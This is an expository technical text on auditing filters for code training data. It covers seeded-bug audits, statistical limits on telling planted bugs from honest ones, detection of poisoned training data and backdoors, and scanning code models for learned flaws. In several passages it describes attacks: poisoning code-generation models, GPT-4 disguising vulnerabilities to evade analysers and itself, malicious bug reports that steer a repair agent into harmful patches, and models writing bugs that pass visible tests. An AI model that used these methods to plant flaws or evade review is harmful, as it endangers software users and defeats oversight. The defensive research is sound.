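
One way to get more realistic seeds is to let a model make its own mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 add new features to Python repositories, and kept the changes that broke an existing test. For comparison, they also told the agent to introduce bugs deliberately. They then measured how often three models fixed each kind of bug. The table also shows how often the models fixed the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, using the same agent software.

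| Model | Real bugs | Deliberate bugs | Bugs from adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The bugs introduced by adding a feature were harder than deliberate ones for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but easier for GPT-4o. They were also harder than the real bugs for all three models, so difficulty alone doesn't make a seed realistic. Size may partly explain why they were harder. The average change behind one of these bugs touched 4.2 files and was about ten times as long as a deliberate bug, because it contained the whole feature.

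The deliberate bugs closely followed the prompt, which suggested shared references and accidental changes to stored data. Most of them involved stored state or altered inputs. An audit seeded only with such bugs would mainly measure how well a filter catches the types mentioned in the prompt. The feature bugs had a more even mix of types, closer to that of real bugs.

Reusing bugs that people have already fixed takes less work. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reversed 13,407 real fixes from 688 repositories, so that each showed how to turn correct code into buggy code. It trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these examples and used it to put new bugs into other programs. In a variant, the model describes the bug in words, and another model makes the change without being told that it will cause a bug.

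Three software engineers compared the synthetic bugs with real ones, each time choosing the one they were more likely to encounter at work. They picked the synthetic bug in 55.9% of comparisons for the basic method and 61.2% for the variant, so on this test the synthetic bugs look at least as plausible as real ones. But four models fixed only 32% to 48% of the basic method's bugs and 17% to 37% of the variant's, compared with 70% to 97% of the real bugs. Models may remember some of the real fixes, which have been public for years, so the true gap in difficulty could be smaller.

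Chen and colleagues tested the feature-adding method again and found no consistent advantage over asking a model to insert bugs deliberately. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash made both kinds of bug, the feature bugs were clearly harder to fix for one of the four models tested, slightly harder for another and slightly easier for the other two. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 29 feature bugs, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result.

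The difference in token use is much clearer. Producing a feature bug took an average of 2.29 million tokens, while a seed from the basic reversed-fix method took about 17,000. For 300 seeds, that is 687 million tokens against about 5 million. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the trained model's usable bugs were still distinct, compared with 62% for a general model told to edit the code.

Without changes, neither method can measure what a test-based filter misses, because both keep only bugs that make an existing test fail. A filter that uses the same tests will catch every seeded bug. The solve rates also measure repair rather than detection, and a bug that is hard to fix may be easy to detect.

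An auditor would also have to keep the bugs that pass the existing tests, and use private tests to confirm that they are bugs. When putting a historical bug back into its own repository, the auditor would have to remove any test that came with the fix. Otherwise the filter would have an advantage it would not have had before the bug was found.

### Bugs inserted by hand

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides an early comparison of inserted and natural bugs, using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as though they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing model reviewer missed it at least once in three attempts. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which other contractors had noticed while rating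 its answers.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, but in only 62.8% of those on natural bugs. Testing it only on inserted bugs would have overstated its advantage over people on natural bugs by at least 17 percentage points.

These are preference rates, so they don't show that CriticGPT caught fewer of the natural bugs. People found the inserted bugs harder to spot, and worse human reviews of those bugs would raise the model's win rate on them even if it caught both kinds equally often. More direct evidence comes from the later hardware comparison described above, in which models missed real bugs three times as often as mutants.

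McAleese and colleagues report that one version of CriticGPT, trained on inserted bugs, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. *Fault-Based Testing* warns more generally that nobody can use seeded faults to estimate how many faults remain if the tests were designed to catch those seeds. A filter's developers should therefore never tune it on the seeds used to audit it.

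The natural bugs were not a random sample either, because someone had already noticed each one. Reversed fixes have the same bias, since somebody had to find each bug before fixing it. Both sources leave out bugs that everyone has missed, which are probably also the hardest for a filter to catch.

### Estimates that need no seeds

*Fault-Based Testing* recommends combining estimates made in different ways. The 1977 Air Force report describes a method that uses only real faults, and credits it to M. Hyman. Two people look for errors independently, and the number that both find is used in place of the number of seeded faults caught. If a test-based filter finds 90 real faults, a model reviewer finds 80, and 60 are on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80/60 = 120. Together they found 110, so about 10 remain.

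This estimate is too low if both methods find the same easy faults, because the overlap is then too large. Two language models would be a poor pair, since Paina and colleagues found that models largely find and miss the same bugs. If the two methods are good at finding different kinds of fault, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Tests and a reviewer that reads code probably differ more in the faults they find than two reviewers do, although tests and the reviewer may still miss the same subtle mistakes.

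Another option is to recheck a random sample of the programs the filter kept. McAleese and colleagues did something similar with answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first person had rated flawless, most of which were not code. Among the answers CriticGPT flagged, people who read its reviews found that 24% had a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second person rated answers from the same set without help, 6% received a similarly poor rating. The 24% applies only to flagged answers, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but it shows that a quick second look may miss serious errors. The recheck should use better evidence than the filter had, such as new tests written from the task description.

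### A protocol with several kinds of seeds

No source of seeds is representative enough to use alone. A reasonable audit would use about 300 seeds from each of several sources:

- mutants, including changed constants, which are cheap and show whether the filter catches simple faults;
- reversed real fixes, with the tests that came with those fixes removed;
- mistakes that agents make during ordinary work, such as adding a feature.

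The miss rate should be reported separately for each source. The table shows invented results for a filter that also caught 90 real faults.

| Source | Seeds missed | Miss rate | Real faults missed, by this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 24 of 300 | 8% | 8 |
| Reversed fixes | 75 of 300 | 25% | 30 |
| Agents' mistakes | 105 of 300 | 35% | 48 |
| All seeds together | 204 of 900 | 23% | 26 |

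The combined rate depends on the chosen mix of seeds, which has no particular connection to the mix of faults in the corpus. The working estimate should be the worst rate, 35%. That may be too pessimistic if the corpus contains mostly simple mistakes, but relying on the 8% for mutants could leave six times as many faults in the training data as expected.

Each source needs enough seeded faults to give a reliable estimate of its rate. With 300 faults, the standard error of the 35% rate is about 3 percentage points. With only 20, it would be 11 points, and the source with the worst rate might be there by chance.

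Even the worst miss rate isn't an upper limit, because real faults may be harder to catch than any of the seeds. Bugs written to pass the visible tests need their own row, because a model that could see the tests succeeded in writing such bugs most of the time. After any change to the filter, the next audit should use new seeds, because the developers will have learned from the old ones.

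## Telling planted bugs from ordinary ones

Suppose a filter finds `age > 18` in a function that should accept anyone aged 18 or over. Testing the function with an age of 18 will show that the code is wrong, but not whether someone made it wrong on purpose, because an honest programmer and an attacker can both leave out the `=`. To tell which it was, we have to rely on differences between the bugs that attackers and honest programmers tend to write, or on evidence from outside the code.

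### A limit on every detector

There is a simple limit on how well any detector can separate the two. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen planted bug is the piece of code *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the same for ordinary bugs. A detector flags *x* with probability *d*(*x*), which is 0 or 1 unless it makes random choices. Its detection rate on planted bugs minus its flag rate on ordinary bugs is

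Σ *d*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))

where the sum covers every possible *x*. The sum is largest when the detector flags exactly those *x* that are more common among planted bugs. That maximum is called the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Therefore, for any detector,

detection rate on planted bugs − flag rate on ordinary bugs ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

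Suppose a detector sees only what kind of bug it is looking at, and the kinds have these invented frequencies:

| Kind of bug | Share of planted bugs | Share of ordinary bugs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Wrong comparison | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Hard-coded password | 10% | 1% | +9 |
| Wrong variable | 10% | 39% | −29 |

The positive differences add up to 29 points, so the distance is 0.29. A detector that flags the first three kinds reaches this limit, flagging 90% of planted bugs and 61% of ordinary ones. A detector that flags only hard-coded passwords has a gap of 9 points, but each flag is stronger evidence because that kind is ten times as common among planted bugs as among ordinary ones. This second detector is more useful when planted bugs are rare.

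An attacker can shrink the distance by copying ordinary bugs. If a share *c* of the planted bugs are random copies of ordinary ones, the distance is at most 1 − *c*. If 80% are copies, the rates at which a detector flags planted and ordinary bugs can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If all are copies, a detector that flags nine in ten planted bugs must also flag nine in ten ordinary ones.

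Cruder methods of planting bugs leave traces. For example, an agent described in the previous section chose a narrow range of bugs when told to insert some. But engineers found bugs inserted by another model as plausible as real ones, so it would be unwise to assume that attackers will use crude methods.

The limit also depends on the information given to the detector. Adding the author, the date or related files to *x* can raise the distance but cannot lower it. Judging several bugs together can also help, since *n* independent bugs from one source can have up to *n* times the distance of one. If the distance is 0.02 for a single bug, it could be as high as 0.4 for 20 bugs from the same account.

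Reaching the limit requires knowing both distributions, and nobody has a large collection of confirmed planted bugs to learn from, so real detectors will do worse.

### An experiment with poisoned training data

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested three detection methods on training data with planted security holes. Each sample paired an English description of a task with a short piece of Python. To poison a sample, Improta kept the description and replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job. Each training set had 1,200 samples, of which 0% to 20% were poisoned.

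Two of the methods use the internal values of a model trained on the data. Spectral signature analysis takes the values the model computes for each sample, finds the directions in which they vary most, and flags the samples that lie furthest along those directions. Activation clustering sorts the samples into two groups by their values in the model's last layer and treats one group as suspicious. The third, Semgrep, is a static analyser with rules for insecure code.

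Semgrep did best. The counts at 15% follow from its published precision and recall.

| Share poisoned | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 91 | – | – |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 15% | about 110 | about 70 | about 52 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Precision rises steeply, although recall hardly changes. Precision rises partly because there are more poisoned samples to find, and partly because false alarms fall from 91 to 38. They fall because Improta replaced secure samples with insecure versions, and Semgrep had often flagged those secure samples by mistake.

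Going from 0% to 20% removed 240 secure samples and 53 false alarms, so Semgrep had flagged about 22% of those secure samples, compared with 4% of the 960 that stayed. It flagged 62% of the insecure versions. For tasks where a security hole is a real possibility, the useful comparison is therefore 62% against 22%, which is much less impressive than a precision of 0.80.

Spectral signatures were nearly useless at low poisoning rates. The last row of this table shows the expected result of flagging a random tenth of the samples.

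| Model | Precision at 5% | Recall at 5% | Precision at 20% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AST-T5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Only CodeT5+ clearly beat chance. Activation clustering did no better, with a highest F1 score of 0.40 when 20% of the data was poisoned. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.33. When no data was poisoned, it wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of samples, depending on the model and settings.

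A real corpus would probably have far less than 5% planted code. Suppose the share is 0.1%, and Semgrep still catches 60% of the planted code and flags other code as often as it did in the unpoisoned set (91 in 1,200, or 7.6%). In a million samples, it would catch 600 of the 1,000 planted ones and flag about 75,700 others, so only 0.8% of the flagged samples would be planted.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. Improta's samples lean heavily towards security-sensitive tasks, and if other code produced false alarms at the same 4% rate as the 960 samples, precision would be 1.5%. But Improta made sure that every unpoisoned sample was secure. An ordinary corpus contains accidental security holes, and Semgrep would flag those as readily as planted ones, which would lower precision again.

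That last point limits what we can conclude about intent from the experiment. It measured how well the methods separate insecure code from secure code, but did not test whether they can separate planted holes from accidental ones.

Much else is untested. CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have about 220 million parameters each, and a larger model might represent security flaws more distinctly, which could help the two methods that depend on a model's internals. The samples were short and all in Python. The lowest poisoning rate was 5%, although Improta notes that real attacks have succeeded at rates below 3%. The planted code worked correctly apart from the security hole, so the results don't cover functions that return wrong answers.

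Improta didn't test language models as reviewers, and they may do much better. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) collected 300 vulnerable samples that GPT-4 had disguised to escape either static analysers or GPT-4 itself. When asked to list any vulnerabilities, GPT-4 found 36% of those disguised from static analysers and 12% of those disguised from itself, while GPT-5 mini found 95% of both. All 300 samples were vulnerable, however, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

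### Harmful patches and hidden backdoors

Tests written by a project's own developers offer only partial protection against planted bugs. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) used malicious bug reports to get a repair agent to write harmful patches for five well-known Python projects. Of the 51 patches, 35 caused no new test failures, 4 caused a few, within the project's usual tolerance, and 12 failed the test suite.

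Some of the 51 patches were meant only to waste the developers' time. Of the 38 meant to create a vulnerability, 24 (63%) caused no new failures. That percentage only approximates a miss rate, because 5 of the 38 didn't create a vulnerability.

The tests rejected 7 of the 14 patches that undid an earlier security fix, compared with 4 of the other 24. Tests added with those fixes probably explain the difference, which is another reason to keep tests with the code when building a corpus. CodeQL, a static analyser, flagged none of the 51 patches. GitHub's Copilot reviewer made a security-related comment on 30 of them, but it presented only one comment with high confidence.

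Backdoors are easier to distinguish from honest mistakes than other planted code is. A backdoor is a hidden feature that gives extra access to anyone who knows a secret input. In one real case, sending a certain user name to a file server opened a session with full control of the machine. Few programmers would write that by accident, so the distributions of planted backdoors and ordinary bugs are far apart.

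*ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to detect backdoors. Its tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). If two similar inputs lead to very different system calls, the tool reports the behaviour. It found all 17 backdoors in a benchmark, in an hour and a half on average, and left a person about seven suspicious behaviours to check.

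A later tool, Lily, compares a program before and after a change. It raises an alarm only if a behaviour is absent from the old version and unusual for the new one. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that Lily detected 90% of backdoored commits and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones. The 90% is a rough figure because there were only 13 backdoored commits. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, about one alarm in 23 would be real, leaving few enough false alarms for people to check.

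Neither tool would detect an age check that uses `>` in place of `>=`, because the faulty check makes no unusual system calls. Both also need a program that runs and accepts generated inputs. Lily can't find backdoors that were already in the first version it analyzes, though a corpus builder with a full commit history could start from an early version.

### A thousand planted bugs in ten million functions

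The numbers are discouraging for planted bugs that look like ordinary ones. In a hypothetical example, a filter checks a corpus of ten million functions, catching 90% of the wrong code and wrongly flagging 2% of the correct code.

| | In the corpus | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 1,000 | 900 |
| Ordinary bugs | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Correct functions | 9,499,000 | 189,980 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 640,880 |

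Only one in 712 flagged functions contains a planted bug. If a person needed ten minutes per function, examining all the flagged functions would take about 107,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

Better tests would help little, because even a perfect check of correctness, which would remove all 189,980 false alarms, would leave 500 ordinary bugs for every planted one. To improve on that ratio, a detector has to distinguish bugs by intent. For half of its flags to be planted bugs, it would have to flag planted bugs at 500 times the rate of ordinary ones. A detector that caught half of the planted bugs and 0.1% of the ordinary ones would achieve this, but by the earlier bound, those rates are possible only if the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.499. Applied to all the bugs in this corpus, the rule about hard-coded passwords would flag 100 planted bugs and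 5,000 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be right.

The assumed 90% catch rate for planted bugs is also generous. A model shown a task's basic tests usually managed to write a bug that passed them. If the filter caught only 10% of the planted bugs, it would flag almost as many functions as before, but only 100 of them would contain planted bugs.

### Evidence outside the code

#### Authorship

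In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux kernel developers under two false names to test whether contributors could slip flawed code into an open-source project. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". According to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), the developers received five patches. Reviewers spotted the faults in three. The developers ignored a fourth, which the researchers said was a genuine fix, because they had come to recognise the sender's name as false. They accepted the fifth, but it was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break.

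The board reasonably concluded that its review process had worked, but three faulty patches are too few to estimate how often reviewers would miss one. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on the experiment and acknowledged that they should have obtained the kernel community's consent.

Kernel developers later used authorship as evidence when choosing which commits to review. In April 2021, other poor-quality patches arrived from the same university, and many developers suspected another trick. They stopped accepting the university's contributions and reviewed 435 earlier commits by its researchers.

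| Result of the review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Needed to be reverted and fixed | 39 |
| Wrong, but already fixed by someone | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the correct patch sent under a false name, which the kernel removed because it doesn't accept anonymous work. Excluding that patch, about 15% of the commits had been wrong. Reviewers used the authors' names to find dozens of real faults, but they found no successful hypocrite commit, because the only patch accepted from that experiment was correct. There is no comparable figure for other contributors, whose older commits might have a similar error rate.

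TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that more than 80 developers helped with the search. Even so, the search missed an account. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) pointed out that a visiting student had sent four patches from an address that wasn't on the board's list.

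The name on a change is easy to fake because Git, the system most projects use to record changes, lets people enter any name and email address, and few developers sign their commits cryptographically. Someone malicious can also control a genuine account. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the PHP language's source code and added a backdoor to the code. Kokkonis and colleagues say that a machine-learning detector based on Git records still produces many false alarms.

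Automated repair also makes intent harder to trace. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, the agent that wrote the patches had no harmful aim, but whoever wrote the bug report did. The researchers recommend storing the origin of the report with each patch. A corpus that keeps only the commit's author would omit the person who intended the harm.

#### Commit history

Once someone has fixed a bug, the version history can show which commit introduced it. The usual method, called SZZ, takes the lines that the fix deleted and finds which commit added them. It fails when the fix only adds code, such as a missing check, because there are no deleted lines to trace. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by finding the data that the new check protects and tracing the code that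 uses it. On three sets totaling 783 real vulnerabilities, this method's recall was 7 to 14 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

This gives a corpus builder an author, a date and a commit message, but only after someone has found and fixed the bug. It is most useful once a planted bug is confirmed, because the same account's other commits are the obvious place to look next. The message can also be a weak clue. A commit described as a formatting change that also removes a permission check deserves a closer look, although careless developers often mix unrelated changes.

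#### Near-duplicates

Comparing copies of a file is more direct. If 50 repositories contain the same file and one copy lacks a check that the others have, somebody may have removed it on purpose. The most common innocent explanation is that the odd copy is old. A builder can test this by searching the original project's history for the faulty version. If it appears there, the copy is probably out of date. Otherwise, someone changed the file after copying it, and that change is worth reading.

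Deduplication that keeps one copy at random would destroy this evidence and might keep the faulty copy, so the comparison has to come first. The comparison can't help with new code that has no copies.

#### Concentration on one task

An attacker who wants a model to make a particular mistake usually has to repeat it. Suppose 2,000 functions in the invented corpus reset passwords, and 5% of them (100) contain an ordinary bug. That count would vary by chance by about 10 either way. If the attacker adds 200 of the 1,000 planted bugs to this group as extra samples, the group will contain about 300 bugs, far more than chance would explain. Two in three bugs in the group are then planted, compared with one in 501 bugs across the corpus.

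Copying real bugs doesn't protect the attacker from this check, because all the copies concern the same task. But the builder doesn't know the task in advance and has to search thousands. Ordinary bugs also form clusters, since a faulty tutorial can put the same mistake into hundreds of repositories. Repeated code would be more suspicious if it had no common source and came from accounts that appeared at about the same time.

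The check also depends on finding the bugs. If the buggy code passes every test, the builder has to look for unusually common code patterns instead. A small attack wouldn't stand out, since five extra bugs are well within normal variation. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grows. If so, planted samples make up a smaller share of larger corpora and are harder to find.

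### Scanning the trained model

Another option is to train a model on the data and check whether it has learned a planted flaw. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan for this. The user names a type of vulnerability and supplies about 20 unfinished programs in which it could appear. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each program, lets the model continue, and compares the structure of the results, ignoring details such as variable names. If one structure dominates, a second language model judges whether it contains the named vulnerability. CodeScan repeats this with other tokens until it finds a vulnerable pattern or runs out of time.

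Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with about seven billion parameters. They had poisoned 84 of the seven-billion-parameter models and left 27 clean. CodeScan flagged all 84, although, judging by its published precision, it recovered a pattern other than the planted one in three of them. It also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, or 7.4%. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be above 20%. A scan took just under an hour on average.

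CodeScan also worked when only a small share of the data was poisoned. In one experiment with 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Yan and colleagues varied that share from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan recovered the planted pattern at every tested rate where the attack worked reliably, and even at rates where the model seldom produced the pattern for users. However, they tried this with only one model and one type of vulnerability.

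When a model was trained on three differently written versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found two and missed the third. The model rarely produced the third version, so writing the flaw in different ways made it harder to detect but also less effective.

CodeScan can find only the types of vulnerability that the user names, and the published tests don't cover ordinary logic errors such as the wrong comparison in the age check. It also can't establish whether a vulnerability was planted deliberately, because a model that had learned a common insecure habit from thousands of honest programmers could produce the same consistent pattern as a poisoned one.

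The scan may be most useful for tracing vulnerable code back to the training data. A builder could fine-tune a small model on a new dataset, scan the model, and search the dataset for any vulnerable pattern the scan finds. Fine-tuning the 117 models took about 2,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 24 hours per model, which is practical for a fine-tuning set. Training a model on a whole pretraining corpus just to scan the model would take far more computing time.

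### When intent matters

A model learns only from the text of its training data, so a planted bug has the same effect on the model as an identical ordinary bug in the same context. A builder deciding whether to drop one faulty function can therefore ignore intent. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board took the same approach to the kernel, where developers removed flawed patches "regardless of intent".

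If a filter could remove all wrong code, there would be no need to tell planted bugs from ordinary ones for training, but no available filter comes close. The best model reviewer in *PROBE* found only about a fifth of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Even with the optimistic assumptions in the example above, filtering leaves 50,000 ordinary bugs and 100 planted ones in the corpus.

It matters whether the remaining bugs were planted, because ordinary bugs are mostly unrelated and pull the model in many directions, while 100 planted bugs may all teach the same flaw. About 100 coordinated samples were enough to install a hidden behaviour in a small fine-tuning set. The same number would probably have less effect in a corpus of ten million functions, but an average error rate would not reveal the risk in either case.

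Intent also changes what to do after finding a bug. An ordinary bug just needs to be corrected, but if the bug was planted, investigators should also search the same account's other work and similar code elsewhere, and warn anyone who runs the affected software. Wrongly accusing a contributor does harm too, so a person should decide whether the bug was planted, based on account records rather than a classifier's score.

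Faulty code can be filtered out without determining whether it was planted. Dropping all 300 faulty functions from the password-reset group would remove only 0.003% of the corpus, which is sensible whether they came from an attacker or a bad tutorial.
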